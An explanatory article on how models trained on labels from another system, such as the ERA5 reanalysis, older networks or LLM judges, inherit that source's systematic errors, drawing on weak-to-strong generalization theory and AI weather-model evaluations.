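# How trained models inherit the errors of the systems that label their data

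## Why a model learns the errors in its labels

Current AI weather models forecast drizzle too often. According to *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026), this is partly because most of them learned about rain from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also overstates how often it drizzles.

In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce labels, which are target outputs paired with inputs. People or instruments supply some labels, but for many tasks it is cheaper, or the only option, to get them from another system, called the label source. This may be a physics simulator, a weather record such as ERA5, an older neural network or an AI judge that grades text. A label source that is a trained model is usually called a teacher, and the model that learns from its outputs is called a student. "Student" can also refer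 to a model that learns from any other label source. Trusted labels are targets that someone obtained independently of the label source and takes as correct. There are usually few of them, which is why developers use a label source.

### Truth plus error

Write the label for an input x as

g(x) = f(x) + e(x) + noise

where f(x) is the correct answer, e(x) is the error that recurs whenever the source labels inputs like x, and the noise varies from label to label and averages to zero. Metrology, the science of measurement, has long drawn this line. The JCGM, the joint committee behind the field's international vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats a measurement. Random error in the JCGM definition varies unpredictably across repeats, with an average generally assumed to be zero.

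A student model seldom sees exactly the same input twice, so we define random and systematic error over similar inputs instead of repeated ones. Random error is label error that averages to zero over similar inputs, and systematic error is label error that recurs in the same direction on them. A simulator that returns the same answer on every run has no noise in the laboratory sense, but it can still be wrong in one direction across a region of inputs. For labels from large language models, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists ambiguous texts and the randomness of sampled outputs as causes of random error. A model makes systematic errors if it scores texts higher than human annotators do or keeps misclassifying one topic.

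Now train a student with squared loss, the usual choice for numerical targets, in which the penalty is the square of the gap between output and label. If the student outputs h for input x, its average penalty is

E[(h − g(x))²] = (h − f(x) − e(x))² + σ²

where E is an average over the noise and σ is the noise's standard deviation. Expanding the square also gives a cross term, but it drops out because the noise averages to zero. No choice of h changes σ². Training can only shrink the other term, which reaches zero at h = f(x) + e(x). That is the average label, and it differs from the correct answer by exactly the systematic error. Nothing in the formula separates f from e, either: any two numbers with the same sum produce the same student.

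This result is standard, and an appendix to a particle physics paper, *Using neural networks for efficient evaluation of high multiplicity scattering amplitudes* (2020), derives it in three lines for any distribution of labels. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) used it to train networks to clean up grainy photographs, with other grainy photographs as targets and no clean images in the training data. When the noise had zero mean, the results were almost as good as with clean targets, with an average image quality of 31.61 decibels against 31.63. Then they corrupted the images with random overlaid text, whose colours do not average out to the colours underneath, and squared loss pulled the restored images towards the average text colour. Switching to absolute loss fixed this because absolute loss targets the median label, and the median pixel was still uncorrupted.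 Which label errors are harmless therefore depends partly on the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a label source reports temperatures with a random error of standard deviation 2 degrees and a constant error of −1.5 degrees. A model trained on these labels in effect averages the ones it sees on similar inputs. Averaging n labels divides the standard deviation of the random error by √n but leaves the constant error unchanged, so the root-mean-square error of the average is √(4/n + 2.25) degrees.

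| Labels averaged | Random part | Constant part | Typical distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

The first hundred labels are well worth having. The next 9,900 buy about a hundredth of a degree.

The derivation assumes a flexible student, one that can settle on the best output for each input separately, and real networks only approximate that. But the floor also appears in less idealised settings. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a teacher that smooths its data too heavily by a fixed amount, and a student that learns to match the teacher's outputs. They prove that for a class of such problems the student's error stays above a fixed constant at any sample size, however one tunes the student. (Averaging away a teacher's random error can still leave a student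 better than its teacher.)

### Blind spots

A constant error of −1.5 is easy to handle, because a handful of trusted labels would reveal it and adding 1.5 to every output would remove it. An error e(x) that is near zero on most inputs and large on a few is harder to detect and correct. A blind spot is a kind of input on which the label source is systematically wrong and gives no sign of it.

If the blind spot covers 2% of inputs, fifty trusted labels drawn at random will miss it entirely more than a third of the time (0.98 to the fiftieth power is 0.36), and an error of 1.5 degrees there moves the overall average by only 0.03 degrees. Confidence scores don't help much. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* that the usual methods for choosing which examples to check select those with low confidence, so they can miss errors the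 model makes with high confidence. But confident errors caused by biased training data tend to cluster among similar inputs, so finding one helps locate others.

High overall accuracy in the labels does not protect a model from their errors. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true coefficient of 1.0, and had three artificial annotators label the side effects. The first flipped 15% of labels at random, so it was 85% accurate. The second was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among the rest. The third was 93.8% accurate, and most of the side effects it missed were in untreated patients. Regressions fitted to the three sets of labels gave coefficients of 0.62, 0.37 and 1.43 respectively, so the least accurate annotator produced the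 estimate closest to the true value.

It still did some, and the decomposition explains why. Random flips of a yes-or-no label are not quite random error in the sense used here, because they move every probability towards one half. If the true probability of a side effect is p, flipping 15% of labels turns it into 0.15 + 0.7p, so e(x) is not zero. The more likely answer stays the same, which is enough for a student that only has to pick a category. This helps to explain a result in Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017). *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* reports that a network still recognised over 90% of handwritten digits after training with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The tolerance lasted as long as the correct label stayed the most common by a small margin, which it does not do in a blind spot.

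A blind spot can also grow in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge's scores become the goal of training, a difference of degree in the judge can become a rule that the student follows.

### Testing on labels from the same source

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, examples they kept out of training. Suppose they test the temperature student, after it has averaged 100 labels, on held-out labels from the same source, and they average many labels per test input so that the noise cancels. Those averages are 1.5 degrees below the true temperature, and so are the student's estimates, give or take 0.2. The test therefore measures an error of about 0.2 degrees when the real error is about 1.5.

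A student that had learned the exact truth would score 1.5 on this test and rank far below the biased one.

Testing AI weather models against the same source they were trained on is standard practice, and the people who do it know the problem. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires participants to train their AI components only on ERA5 and then scores them against ERA5, while acknowledging that observations poorly constrain some ERA5 variables, including rainfall. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, use ERA5 as both input and reference, and state that it is not the true state of the atmosphere. Their reason, fairness, is a decent one. If every model learned from ERA5, scoring them all on ERA5 shows which learned it best without penalising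 any of them for its faults, but it doesn't measure how closely any of them matches the actual weather.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the data used to score a forecast. Some of the AI models it compares had their final training on the starting states of operational forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). These models beat ECMWF's own physics-based forecasts by a good margin when scored against those starting states. When they were scored against ERA5, the margin shrank considerably, and at high temperature thresholds it disappeared. A model trained only on ERA5 kept a strong lead at every threshold when scored against ERA5. Some of the operationally trained models' advantage was real, though, since even against ERA5 they missed fewer record-breaking heat events than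 the physics-based model did.

The problem also arises with language models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three large models each answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained small student models on each set of answers, and then used the large models as judges. Their bias score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the pair, the score averaged 23.6% for one type of student and 27.9% for another. With GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, it was close to zero. Those two judges may not have favoured their own students, or they may have similar preferences, since the score measures only differences between the judges.

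### Faults that look like inherited error

A student can make the same errors as its label source for reasons unrelated to the labels. Drizzle is an example, because it has at least two other causes.

The loss function can make a model smooth its predictions even when the labels are perfect. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain will certainly fall in one of ten neighbouring grid cells, and nothing in the input indicates which. Under squared loss, the best forecast is 1 millimetre in all ten, so the model predicts drizzle everywhere instead of a downpour in one cell. Lehtinen and colleagues describe the same effect in image sharpening, where a network averages all the plausible positions of an edge and returns a blur. Changing the loss while keeping the labels tests whether the loss is responsible. Schmitt and colleagues note that newer losses, which score a spread of forecasts instead of a single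 one, remove some of the smoothing. Luo and colleagues compared several models on the same tornado cases and found that smoothing also varies with the design of the network.

Drizzle can also come from the student's failure to fit its labels. An earlier version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI forecasting model, strongly over-predicted rain below 1 millimetre. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) attributes most of the correction to placing bounds on the model's output, a change to the student rather than to the labels. A poor fit normally shows up as high error on the training data. That sign is unreliable when the labels are noisy, because the penalty never falls below σ² even for a perfect fit, so the student's output has to be compared with averaged labels.

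Gaps in the sampled inputs can cause errors even when every label is correct. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on correctly labelled images of black dogs and white or brown cats. It can separate the two by colour alone, and it then labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Adding correctly labelled white dogs would fix this, but adding examples from a source that systematically mislabels white dogs as cats would reinforce the mistake. If this classifier were then used as a teacher, its sampling gap would cause errors in the labels its student learned from.

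### Telling them apart

The cleanest test for inherited error is to change only the label source. *Prithvi-Precip* (Pfreundschuh, Kummerow and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a rain forecasting model with the same architecture and procedure. One learned from rainfall in MERRA-2, a NASA reconstruction of past weather similar to ERA5, and the other from IMERG, a set of satellite estimates. The study scored both copies against MERRA-2, IMERG and a source neither had trained on, rain-gauge-corrected radar over the United States.

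Each copy did best on its own label source and worse on the radar. Of the two, the MERRA-2 copy had the better score on its own source, but on the radar it did worse than the IMERG copy at every lead time and on every measure. The paper's explanation for the MERRA-2 copy's advantage on its own source is that, for about the first 30 hours of a forecast, MERRA-2's rainfall remains predictable from MERRA-2's own starting state, which the model receives as input. This fits the decomposition well, because error that is predictable from the input is e(x), and learning it raises the score on labels from the same source.

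Swapping labels shows less when the results aren't checked against an independent reference. Schmitt and colleagues also kept the architecture and loss fixed and replaced ERA5 rain with IMERG rain, but they scored the result mainly against IMERG. Their result is good evidence that a model's drizzle follows its labels, but weaker evidence that the new forecasts are closer to real rain, because IMERG has its own errors and the new model could have learned them.

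Errors measured against independent observations also need careful interpretation. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, call it circular to test AI weather models on the data used to train them, so they checked seven models against 458 Indian weather stations instead. The errors were 15–45% larger than against ERA5. Some of that gap is not inherited error, because a station measures one point while a forecast describes the average over a grid cell many kilometres wide. Even a perfect forecast would therefore differ somewhat from the station's reading. Pfreundschuh and colleagues give the same caution about rain gauges in Brazil. A larger error against stations is thus only suggestive evidence of inherited error, and much weaker than a reversal in the ranking of two otherwise identical models, like the one on the radar data.

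The reference's errors also have to be independent of the labeler's, and using a system with a different name or manufacturer does not guarantee that. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared labels from generative language models with manual ones. The models agreed more with each other than with the human annotators on the roughly 80% of texts that were not easy. Comparing two systems will not reveal the errors they share.

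## Which label errors a student keeps and which it filters out

A fully flexible student learns the truth plus all of the systematic error in its labels, but real students have limits. A linear model can produce only weighted sums of its features, and a large network may stop training before it has fitted everything in its labels. These limits sometimes make a student more accurate than its label source, because the student cannot reproduce some forms of the source's error.

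Most of the theory comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model trained only on labels from a less capable one (a weak supervisor) becomes more accurate than that supervisor. The mathematics applies to any label source.

### Projecting the labels

Suppose a student can output only weighted sums of a fixed set of features and has unlimited labels g = f + e, where f is the truth and e is the systematic error. The label source's mean squared error is then ‖e‖², where ‖h‖² denotes the average of h(x)² over the inputs for any function h.

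Every function h splits into two parts, h = Ph + Qh. Ph, the projection of h, is the closest function that the student can represent, and Qh is the remainder. The product of the two parts averages to zero over the inputs, so ‖h‖² = ‖Ph‖² + ‖Qh‖² by Pythagoras's theorem.

Training with squared loss brings the student as close to the labels as it can get, which is Pg. Projection is linear, so Pg = Pf + Pe. Subtracting the truth, f = Pf + Qf, gives the student's error:

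Pg − f = Pe − Qf

The student can represent Pe, and Qf is a remainder, so the two squares simply add. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the result this way:

student's mean squared error = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖²

label source's mean squared error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

The term ‖Qf‖², called A, is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, and ‖Pe‖² is the error it inherits. The label source's error exceeds the student's by ‖Qe‖² − A, so the student is more accurate than its label source when the part of the label error it cannot represent is larger than the part of the truth it cannot represent.

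Two teachers with the same mean squared error can produce students with different mean squared errors. Suppose each input has two properties, u and v, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The truth is 3u, and the student can output only multiples of u. One teacher's error is u + 2v and another's is 2u + v, so both have a mean squared error of 5. The first teacher's labels are 4u + 2v. When u is 1, the label is 6 or 2 depending on v, and the student learns the average, 4. It therefore learns 4u, with a mean squared error of 1. The second teacher's labels are 5u + v, so its student learns 5u, with a mean squared error of 4.

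Both teachers are deterministic. The error 2v recurs every time v takes the same value, so by the earlier definition it is systematic. But if a student's outputs cannot depend on v, the error averages to zero over the inputs that the student treats alike, so for that student it is random. Which inputs count as similar depends on the student. A student that could also represent v would reproduce either teacher exactly, with an error of 5, so making a student more flexible can stop it from filtering out label errors.

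In this example the student can represent the whole truth, so A is zero. Li and Cai's own version sets A to 2 and keeps the teachers' error at 5. The student's error is then 3 in the favourable case and 6 in the other, where using the teacher's labels directly would have been better.

### The misfit identity

An earlier result reaches the same conclusion from a quantity that is easier to measure. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define misfit as the student's mean squared error on the teacher's labels, which is how far the student fails to copy its teacher. They prove that

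student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are measured against the truth. In the first case above, the labels are 4u + 2v and the student outputs 4u. The misfit is the mean square of 2v, which is 4, and 5 − 4 = 1.

The proof is geometric and assumes that the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also available, and that the truth is in this set. Training finds the point in the set nearest to the labels. The angle between the directions from this point to the labels and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the labels. The inequality follows from this. For the projection student, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality.

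The result is attractive because anyone can compute misfit without trusted labels, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. Suppose the truth is 3u + 2v and the teacher is perfect. The student still learns 3u and the misfit is still 4, but the student is now worse than its teacher by 4. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student discarded either error or truth. Charikar and colleagues produced this reversal by swapping the weak and strong models in their simulations, after which the misfit matched the accuracy lost instead of the accuracy gained.

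They also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth and have finitely many labels. This version adds slack terms to the bound. The terms that depend on sample size shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels. In a test on real data, they trained a linear layer on top of a large pretrained model of molecules, using labels from much smaller models. On lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a compound dissolves in fat, the student with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit also had the lowest true error. Its true error was 1.07, above the idealised bound of 0.90. The student's true error exceeded the idealised bound for all eight teachers, so the slack matters in practice. Choosing a student this way also requires the teacher's true error, which takes trusted labels to measure.

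*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption, which adds an error term. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the improvement. In classification, the student's error can differ from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training reduces that disagreement, and the more it does so, the less room the student has to improve on the teacher. A similar bound ties the student's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) to the teacher's, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident teacher will be overconfident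 too.

### A worse labeller can be a better teacher

If a student filters out some errors and inherits others, the accuracy of a label source is a poor guide to its value for training. Suppose two sources have unrelated errors. Split each mean squared error into the part that the student can represent and the part that it cannot:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error the student can represent | 0.01 | 1 |
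| Error the student cannot represent | 99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 99.01 | 1.01 |

The most accurate blend of labels puts 99% of the weight on source 2, but a student trained on it inherits an error of about 0.98. The best blend for the student puts 99% of the weight on source 1, whose labels are almost a hundred times worse, and the student inherits an error of about 0.01. This is a numerical case of a construction by Li and Cai, who prove that the ratio between the two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large.

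The numbers are extreme by design. In a less contrived simulation with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of 0.34 between a source's accuracy and its value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly over all directions. They do not settle how often accuracy and value diverge in real systems.

The same reasoning applies to adding a second source. If the sources' errors are u + v and u − v, averaging their labels cancels v and lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1. A student that can represent only u gains nothing from this, because it was filtering out v anyway and both sources share the error u. If the errors are instead u + v and 2v, no blend of the labels has a lower error than the first source alone, but the same student would inherit no error from the second source's labels because it filters out v.

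### Filters that don't need a limited student

Large networks can represent nearly any function, so a strict limit on what the student can represent seldom fully explains why it filters out some label errors. Other parts of training can also filter errors, and theorists have studied several of them under fairly specific assumptions.

**Regularization.** Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero by penalising large ones. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a teacher and student that both use it, where the true function is linear in many independent Gaussian features. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the teacher fits some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can reduce the resulting error. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the optimum, this student can never outperform the teacher. A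 student whose penalty shrinks the coefficients of unimportant features more than those of important ones can outperform even an optimally tuned teacher.

Shrinkage also complicates the projection formula, because label errors can cancel the student's own bias. Li and Cai give a minimal example in which the correct answer is 1 and the student outputs half of whatever label it is trained on. It outputs 0.5 when the labels are correct, but 1 when they are wrongly set to 2.

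**Early stopping.** Gradient training learns some components of a function faster than others. When only the network's output layer is trained, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each component by time t, where ψ is that component's speed. At t = 5, a component with speed 1 is 99% learned, while one with speed 0.01 is only 5% learned. If the true function lies mostly in fast components and the teacher's errors mostly in slow ones, a student stopped at t = 5 has learned most of the true function and little of the error.

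*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how much a student can improve on its teacher. The teacher is a narrow network with a fixed random first layer, trained on the true answers as well as its width allows, and the student is an infinitely wide version. A student trained to the end reproduces the teacher. If the true answers are scaled to a mean square of 1, the student's error can at best fall to about the square of the teacher's, for example from 0.01 to 0.0001. Assuming that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, the paper shows that a well-chosen stopping time achieves this when the student learns all parts of the true function at the same speed. When it learns some parts faster than others, no single stopping time suits every part, and the gain can be smaller. The best stopping time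 also depends on the true function, so choosing it well would normally require some trusted labels.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds a similar pattern in a student that learns its own features. The student is a small convolutional network trained on artificial data with labels from a linear one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can undo the correction.

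Extra labels were at worst useless in the earlier averaging example, but Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that they can do harm. Their teacher and student are identical linear models, trained to completion without any penalty. If the student has fewer labels than coefficients, many settings of the coefficients fit the labels perfectly, and training picks the smallest, which cannot fully reproduce the teacher. The lost part may be mostly the teacher's noise. The student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because with too few it also loses the truth and with too many it recovers the noise. The exact range depends on the noise and on how much the features differ in size. In a second model, where the student is wider than the teacher, whichever is scarcer, labels or width, controls the filtering.

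A student can filter out some of its teacher's errors when the two rely on different features from pretraining. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of recognising a car's brand either from its logo, which takes few features, or from its overall design, which takes many. If the teacher relies on design, its mistakes depend on the car's design and are almost unrelated to the logo. For a student that relies on the logo, those mistakes act like independent noise and average out as the number of labels grows. The analysis assumes Gaussian features and covers errors that come from noise in the teacher's training data.

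*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to fixed internal features. Under this assumption, a student copies the mistakes it can express with its principal features, which are roughly those that vary strongly and consistently across the data. It may fit other wrong labels during training and still give correct answers on new inputs. This result holds only if the remaining features are weak or nearly patternless.

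Filtering does not remove the errors a teacher makes because it lacks a relevant feature. Suppose the true value is 3u + w, but the teacher has not learned w and labels everything 3u. A student able to represent both u and w fits these labels perfectly and never learns w. The more capable the student, the more of these errors it can inherit. In Xue and colleagues' terms, the harmful errors lie where the student's features cover what the teacher's features miss. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same limit in linear regression, where the student filters out much of the teacher's noise but discards learnable information to match a deficient teacher. A student can avoid this error if it has already learned w. Moniri and Hassani analyse a nonlinear model in which pretraining has supplied the hard part of a task, and the student learns the easy part from its teacher without losing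 the hard part.

### Errors that label sources have in common

All the formulas so far require the true labels, which nobody training on a label source has. One substitute is to compare labels from several sources and see where they disagree.

Comparing labels from different sources cannot reveal an error that all the sources share. If two sources give labels f + e₁ and f + e₂, where f is the truth and e₁ and e₂ are their errors, the labels differ by e₁ − e₂. The truth cancels, and so does any error common to both. More generally, adding any function h to the truth and subtracting it from every source's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so comparing them cannot show whether h belongs to the truth or to the errors.

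Li and Cai illustrate this with two worlds that look identical but call for opposite decisions. Each input has three independent properties, u, z and v, each +1 or −1, and the student can represent u and z but not v. In both worlds, source 1 gives the label 2u + z + v and source 2 gives −2u + z − v. The worlds differ only in the true label, which is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B.

| Mean squared error | World A | World B |
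|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Source 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student trained on source 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student trained on source 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student trained on the best blend | 2 | 2 |

The best blend gives source 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. Using the wrong world's weights raises the student's error from 2 to 3. Training on source 1 alone raises error by 1 in world A and lowers it by 3 in world B. The inputs, the labels and every possible student are the same in both worlds, so without trusted labels, no procedure can be right more than half the time in both worlds about whether source 1 is worth training on. The safest choice is to weight the sources equally, which gives an error 0.25 above the best blend's in either world.

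If we also knew that the student could represent the truth, the misfit identity would give the gain from training on each source. It would not give the best weights, because the truth could be either ½u or −½u, which leaves the same ambiguity between 5/8 and 3/8.

Knowing how accurate each teacher is doesn't necessarily help either. In another of Li and Cai's constructions, the truth is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. One teacher can represent only u and the other only v, and each has learned its part perfectly. Both have a mean squared error of 5 in either case. Neither can represent z, and for a certain student the sign of the z term determines which teacher is better.

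Statistical methods that infer reliability from agreement rule out a common error by assuming that the sources' errors are independent. Li and Cai show that choosing weights for a student requires a somewhat different assumption, that each source's error is uncorrelated with the students trained on the other sources. With three or more sources, this assumption leaves only one number unknown, but that number cannot be determined, or the assumption tested, from unlabeled data.

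### How many trusted labels it takes

A single exact trusted label would be enough to distinguish world A from world B, because the two truths have opposite signs on every input. Real problems allow many more possible truths, and their trusted labels are noisy. Even so, a modest number of trusted labels can be enough, because choosing between sources requires only a few facts about the truth.

To see why, let s₁ and s₂ be students trained on two sources. Expanding the squares gives

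error of s₁ − error of s₂ = ‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2 × average of f(x)(s₁(x) − s₂(x))

The first two terms can be computed without the true labels. The last term depends on them only through one average, which one can estimate by multiplying each trusted label by the difference between the students' outputs and taking the mean. In the example, the difference is 4u, and the average is +2 in world A and −2 in world B. The first student is therefore better by 4 in world A and worse by 4 in world B, as the table shows.

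With m sources there are at most m − 1 such averages, however many features the student has. Li and Cai show that choosing the weights this way leaves an expected excess error of at most Vk/n, where k is the number of unknown averages, n is the number of trusted labels and V is a bound on the mean square of those labels. With nine sources and V = 1, 800 trusted labels keep the expected excess to at most 0.01. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor, though the constant in their proof is small. Someone who knows exactly how the teachers were trained can recover part of the truth from their outputs, which lowers k, sometimes to zero.

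Trusted labels can also be used to decide whether to train a student on a source or use the source's labels directly. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the two options, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. The number of sources matters only if the parts that the student does not absorb differ from source to source. In simulations with equal margins, about 100 to 110 trusted labels were enough for either 2 or 256 sources when those parts were duplicates of one another. When the parts were independent, the requirement rose from 175 labels for 2 sources to 749 for 256.

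These figures assume that the trusted labels cover any blind spots. Li and Cai choose which inputs to label at random, so the trusted labels can miss a rare blind spot, like the earlier one covering 2% of inputs. If a region has probability p and the unknown part of the truth there can be as large as B, the region adds pB²(1 − p)ⁿ to the worst-case excess error with n trusted labels, even if those labels are noiseless. Deliberately choosing which inputs to check might work better, but Li and Cai do not analyze that approach.

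One could also ignore the label sources and train on the trusted labels alone. The error of this approach grows with the number of features that matter for the task, which may be in the thousands, while weighting nine sources involves only eight unknowns. Label sources are therefore most useful when trusted labels are scarce. But even the best blend of sources has some error that using more trusted labels to choose the weights cannot remove. With enough trusted labels, training directly on them gives lower error. Li and Cai calculate this crossover point only for Gaussian data.

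### What changes for fine-tuned networks

Li and Cai's formulas require a learner that is linear in the labels, meaning that training it on the average of two sets of labels must produce the average of the students trained on each set. Linear models on fixed features satisfy this, as does gradient training of such models from zero with a fixed stopping time. Retuning the penalty or the stopping time for each set of labels makes the learner nonlinear in the labels. So does ordinary fine-tuning, which changes a network's features as well as its final layer. Li and Cai's experiments are also entirely synthetic.

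Researchers disagree about how far fine-tuning departs from linearity. Xue and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning of large language models mostly stays close to a linear regime, and their measure of feature overlap, which needs no task labels, tracked the performance of fully fine-tuned models. Moniri and Hassani accept that this often holds but point out that in the original language-model experiments, updating the features gave much larger gains than training only a final layer. A linear theory cannot explain that extra improvement. It may still predict which students do better than others, but we should not expect its exact error values to carry over.

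The result on common error also holds for nonlinear students. If h, the error shared by all the label sources, were instead part of the truth, every label would be the same, and so would any student trained on those labels, whatever its architecture. A pretrained network has information from outside the labels, which could in principle distinguish the two cases. But using that information means assuming that the pretraining data were right where the label sources are wrong, and the labels can't be used to check that assumption.

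## Weather models trained on reanalysis

Weather forecasting is a good place to test these ideas because the label source is public and instruments around the world measure many of the quantities it estimates. That source is usually ERA5, which most of the leading AI weather models train on by default, according to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a long record of past weather that ECMWF makes by running one fixed system over historical observations. A model that learns to reproduce such a record is called an emulator. Some ERA5 values follow measurements closely, while others come almost entirely from a physics-based forecasting model, and the emulator's training data doesn't mark which are which.

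### How ERA5 combines forecasts with observations

Observations are too unevenly spread to give a complete map of the atmosphere. Data assimilation fills the gaps with a physics model. It adjusts a short forecast, called the background, towards new observations to produce an analysis, which ECMWF describes as the best fit to both. The next short forecast starts from this analysis.

ERA5 uses a 2016 version of ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) as its physics model, with grid points 31 km apart. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of observations ERA5 uses grew from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to 24 million in 2019.

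A single temperature reading shows how the adjustment works. Suppose the background is b, with a typical error of σ_b, and a station at the same spot reports y, with a typical error of σ_o. The analysis is the value a that minimises

(a − b)²/σ_b² + (a − y)²/σ_o²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = b + K(y − b), where K = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_o²)

For the temperature two metres above the ground, ERA5 assumes errors of 1.5 degrees for the background forecast and 2 degrees for a station report. K is then 0.36, so the analysis moves 36% of the way from the forecast to the report.

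If the physics model always runs 1 degree too warm at this spot and the station is right on average, the analysis is 0.64 degrees too warm, however many years the record covers. Ten stations side by side, with independent errors, would raise K to 0.85 and leave 0.15 degrees of the bias. With no station in range, K is zero and the whole degree remains. The real scheme weights the 50 nearest stations by distance and height, but there too, the fewer the observations, the more of the physics model's systematic error ends up in the labels.

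### Rain, cyclones and sparsely observed regions

ERA5's rainfall comes from short forecasts, not from this adjustment. ECMWF starts these forecasts from the analyses twice a day and runs them for 18 hours, and its documentation lists total precipitation as available only from them. Observations affect the rainfall indirectly, by improving the temperature, wind and humidity from which each forecast starts. Gupta and colleagues note that ERA5 assimilates no rainfall data over India.

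The weather model behind ERA5 has a 31 km grid, which is too coarse to simulate individual storm clouds. It estimates their rain from the average conditions in each grid cell, using a simplified formula called a parameterization. This formula triggers rain too often. Schmitt and colleagues cite research in which ERA5 showed rain in the tropics about twice as often as several satellite products did, and at the wrong time of day. ERA5 also underestimated rain from large clusters of tropical thunderstorms by 25–34%. These clusters supply over half of all tropical rain.

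ERA5 has a similar problem with tropical cyclones. It gives the average wind in a grid cell, which is bound to be lower than the strongest wind at a point near the storm's centre. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, cite evidence that reanalyses understate maximum winds by more than their coarse resolution explains. Reanalyses are somewhat more accurate for central pressure.

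Christensen and colleagues found that a typical analysis used only 20–30 temperature observations over an area of Ethiopia about 700 km square. Where observations are this sparse, one bad report can shift the estimate over a very large area.

### The same errors in forecasts

Gupta and colleagues compared day-ahead rain forecasts with gauge readings in four regions of India during the 2024 monsoon. They tested GraphCast and GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, which ECMWF has run operationally since 2025. All three models forecast light, moderate and heavy rain about as often as ERA5 contains it. Compared with the gauge readings, they forecast too much weak rain and too little moderate or heavy rain. Forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS also correlated more strongly with ERA5's rain than with the gauge readings.

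Some of the mismatch would occur even with perfect labels, because gauges measure single points. The close match with ERA5 is better evidence of inherited errors.

Schmitt and colleagues compared how often each model forecast more than 50 mm of rain in a day with how often the satellite product IMERG recorded that much. AIFS-CRPS, the version of AIFS that produces a spread of forecasts, and the physics-based IFS both forecast such days about 30% as often as IMERG recorded them. The IFS did not learn its rain from ERA5, so training cannot explain its shortfall, but it uses the same kind of rain parameterization as the model behind ERA5. If AIFS-CRPS had inherited the error from ERA5, we would expect it to fall short by about as much as the IFS does.

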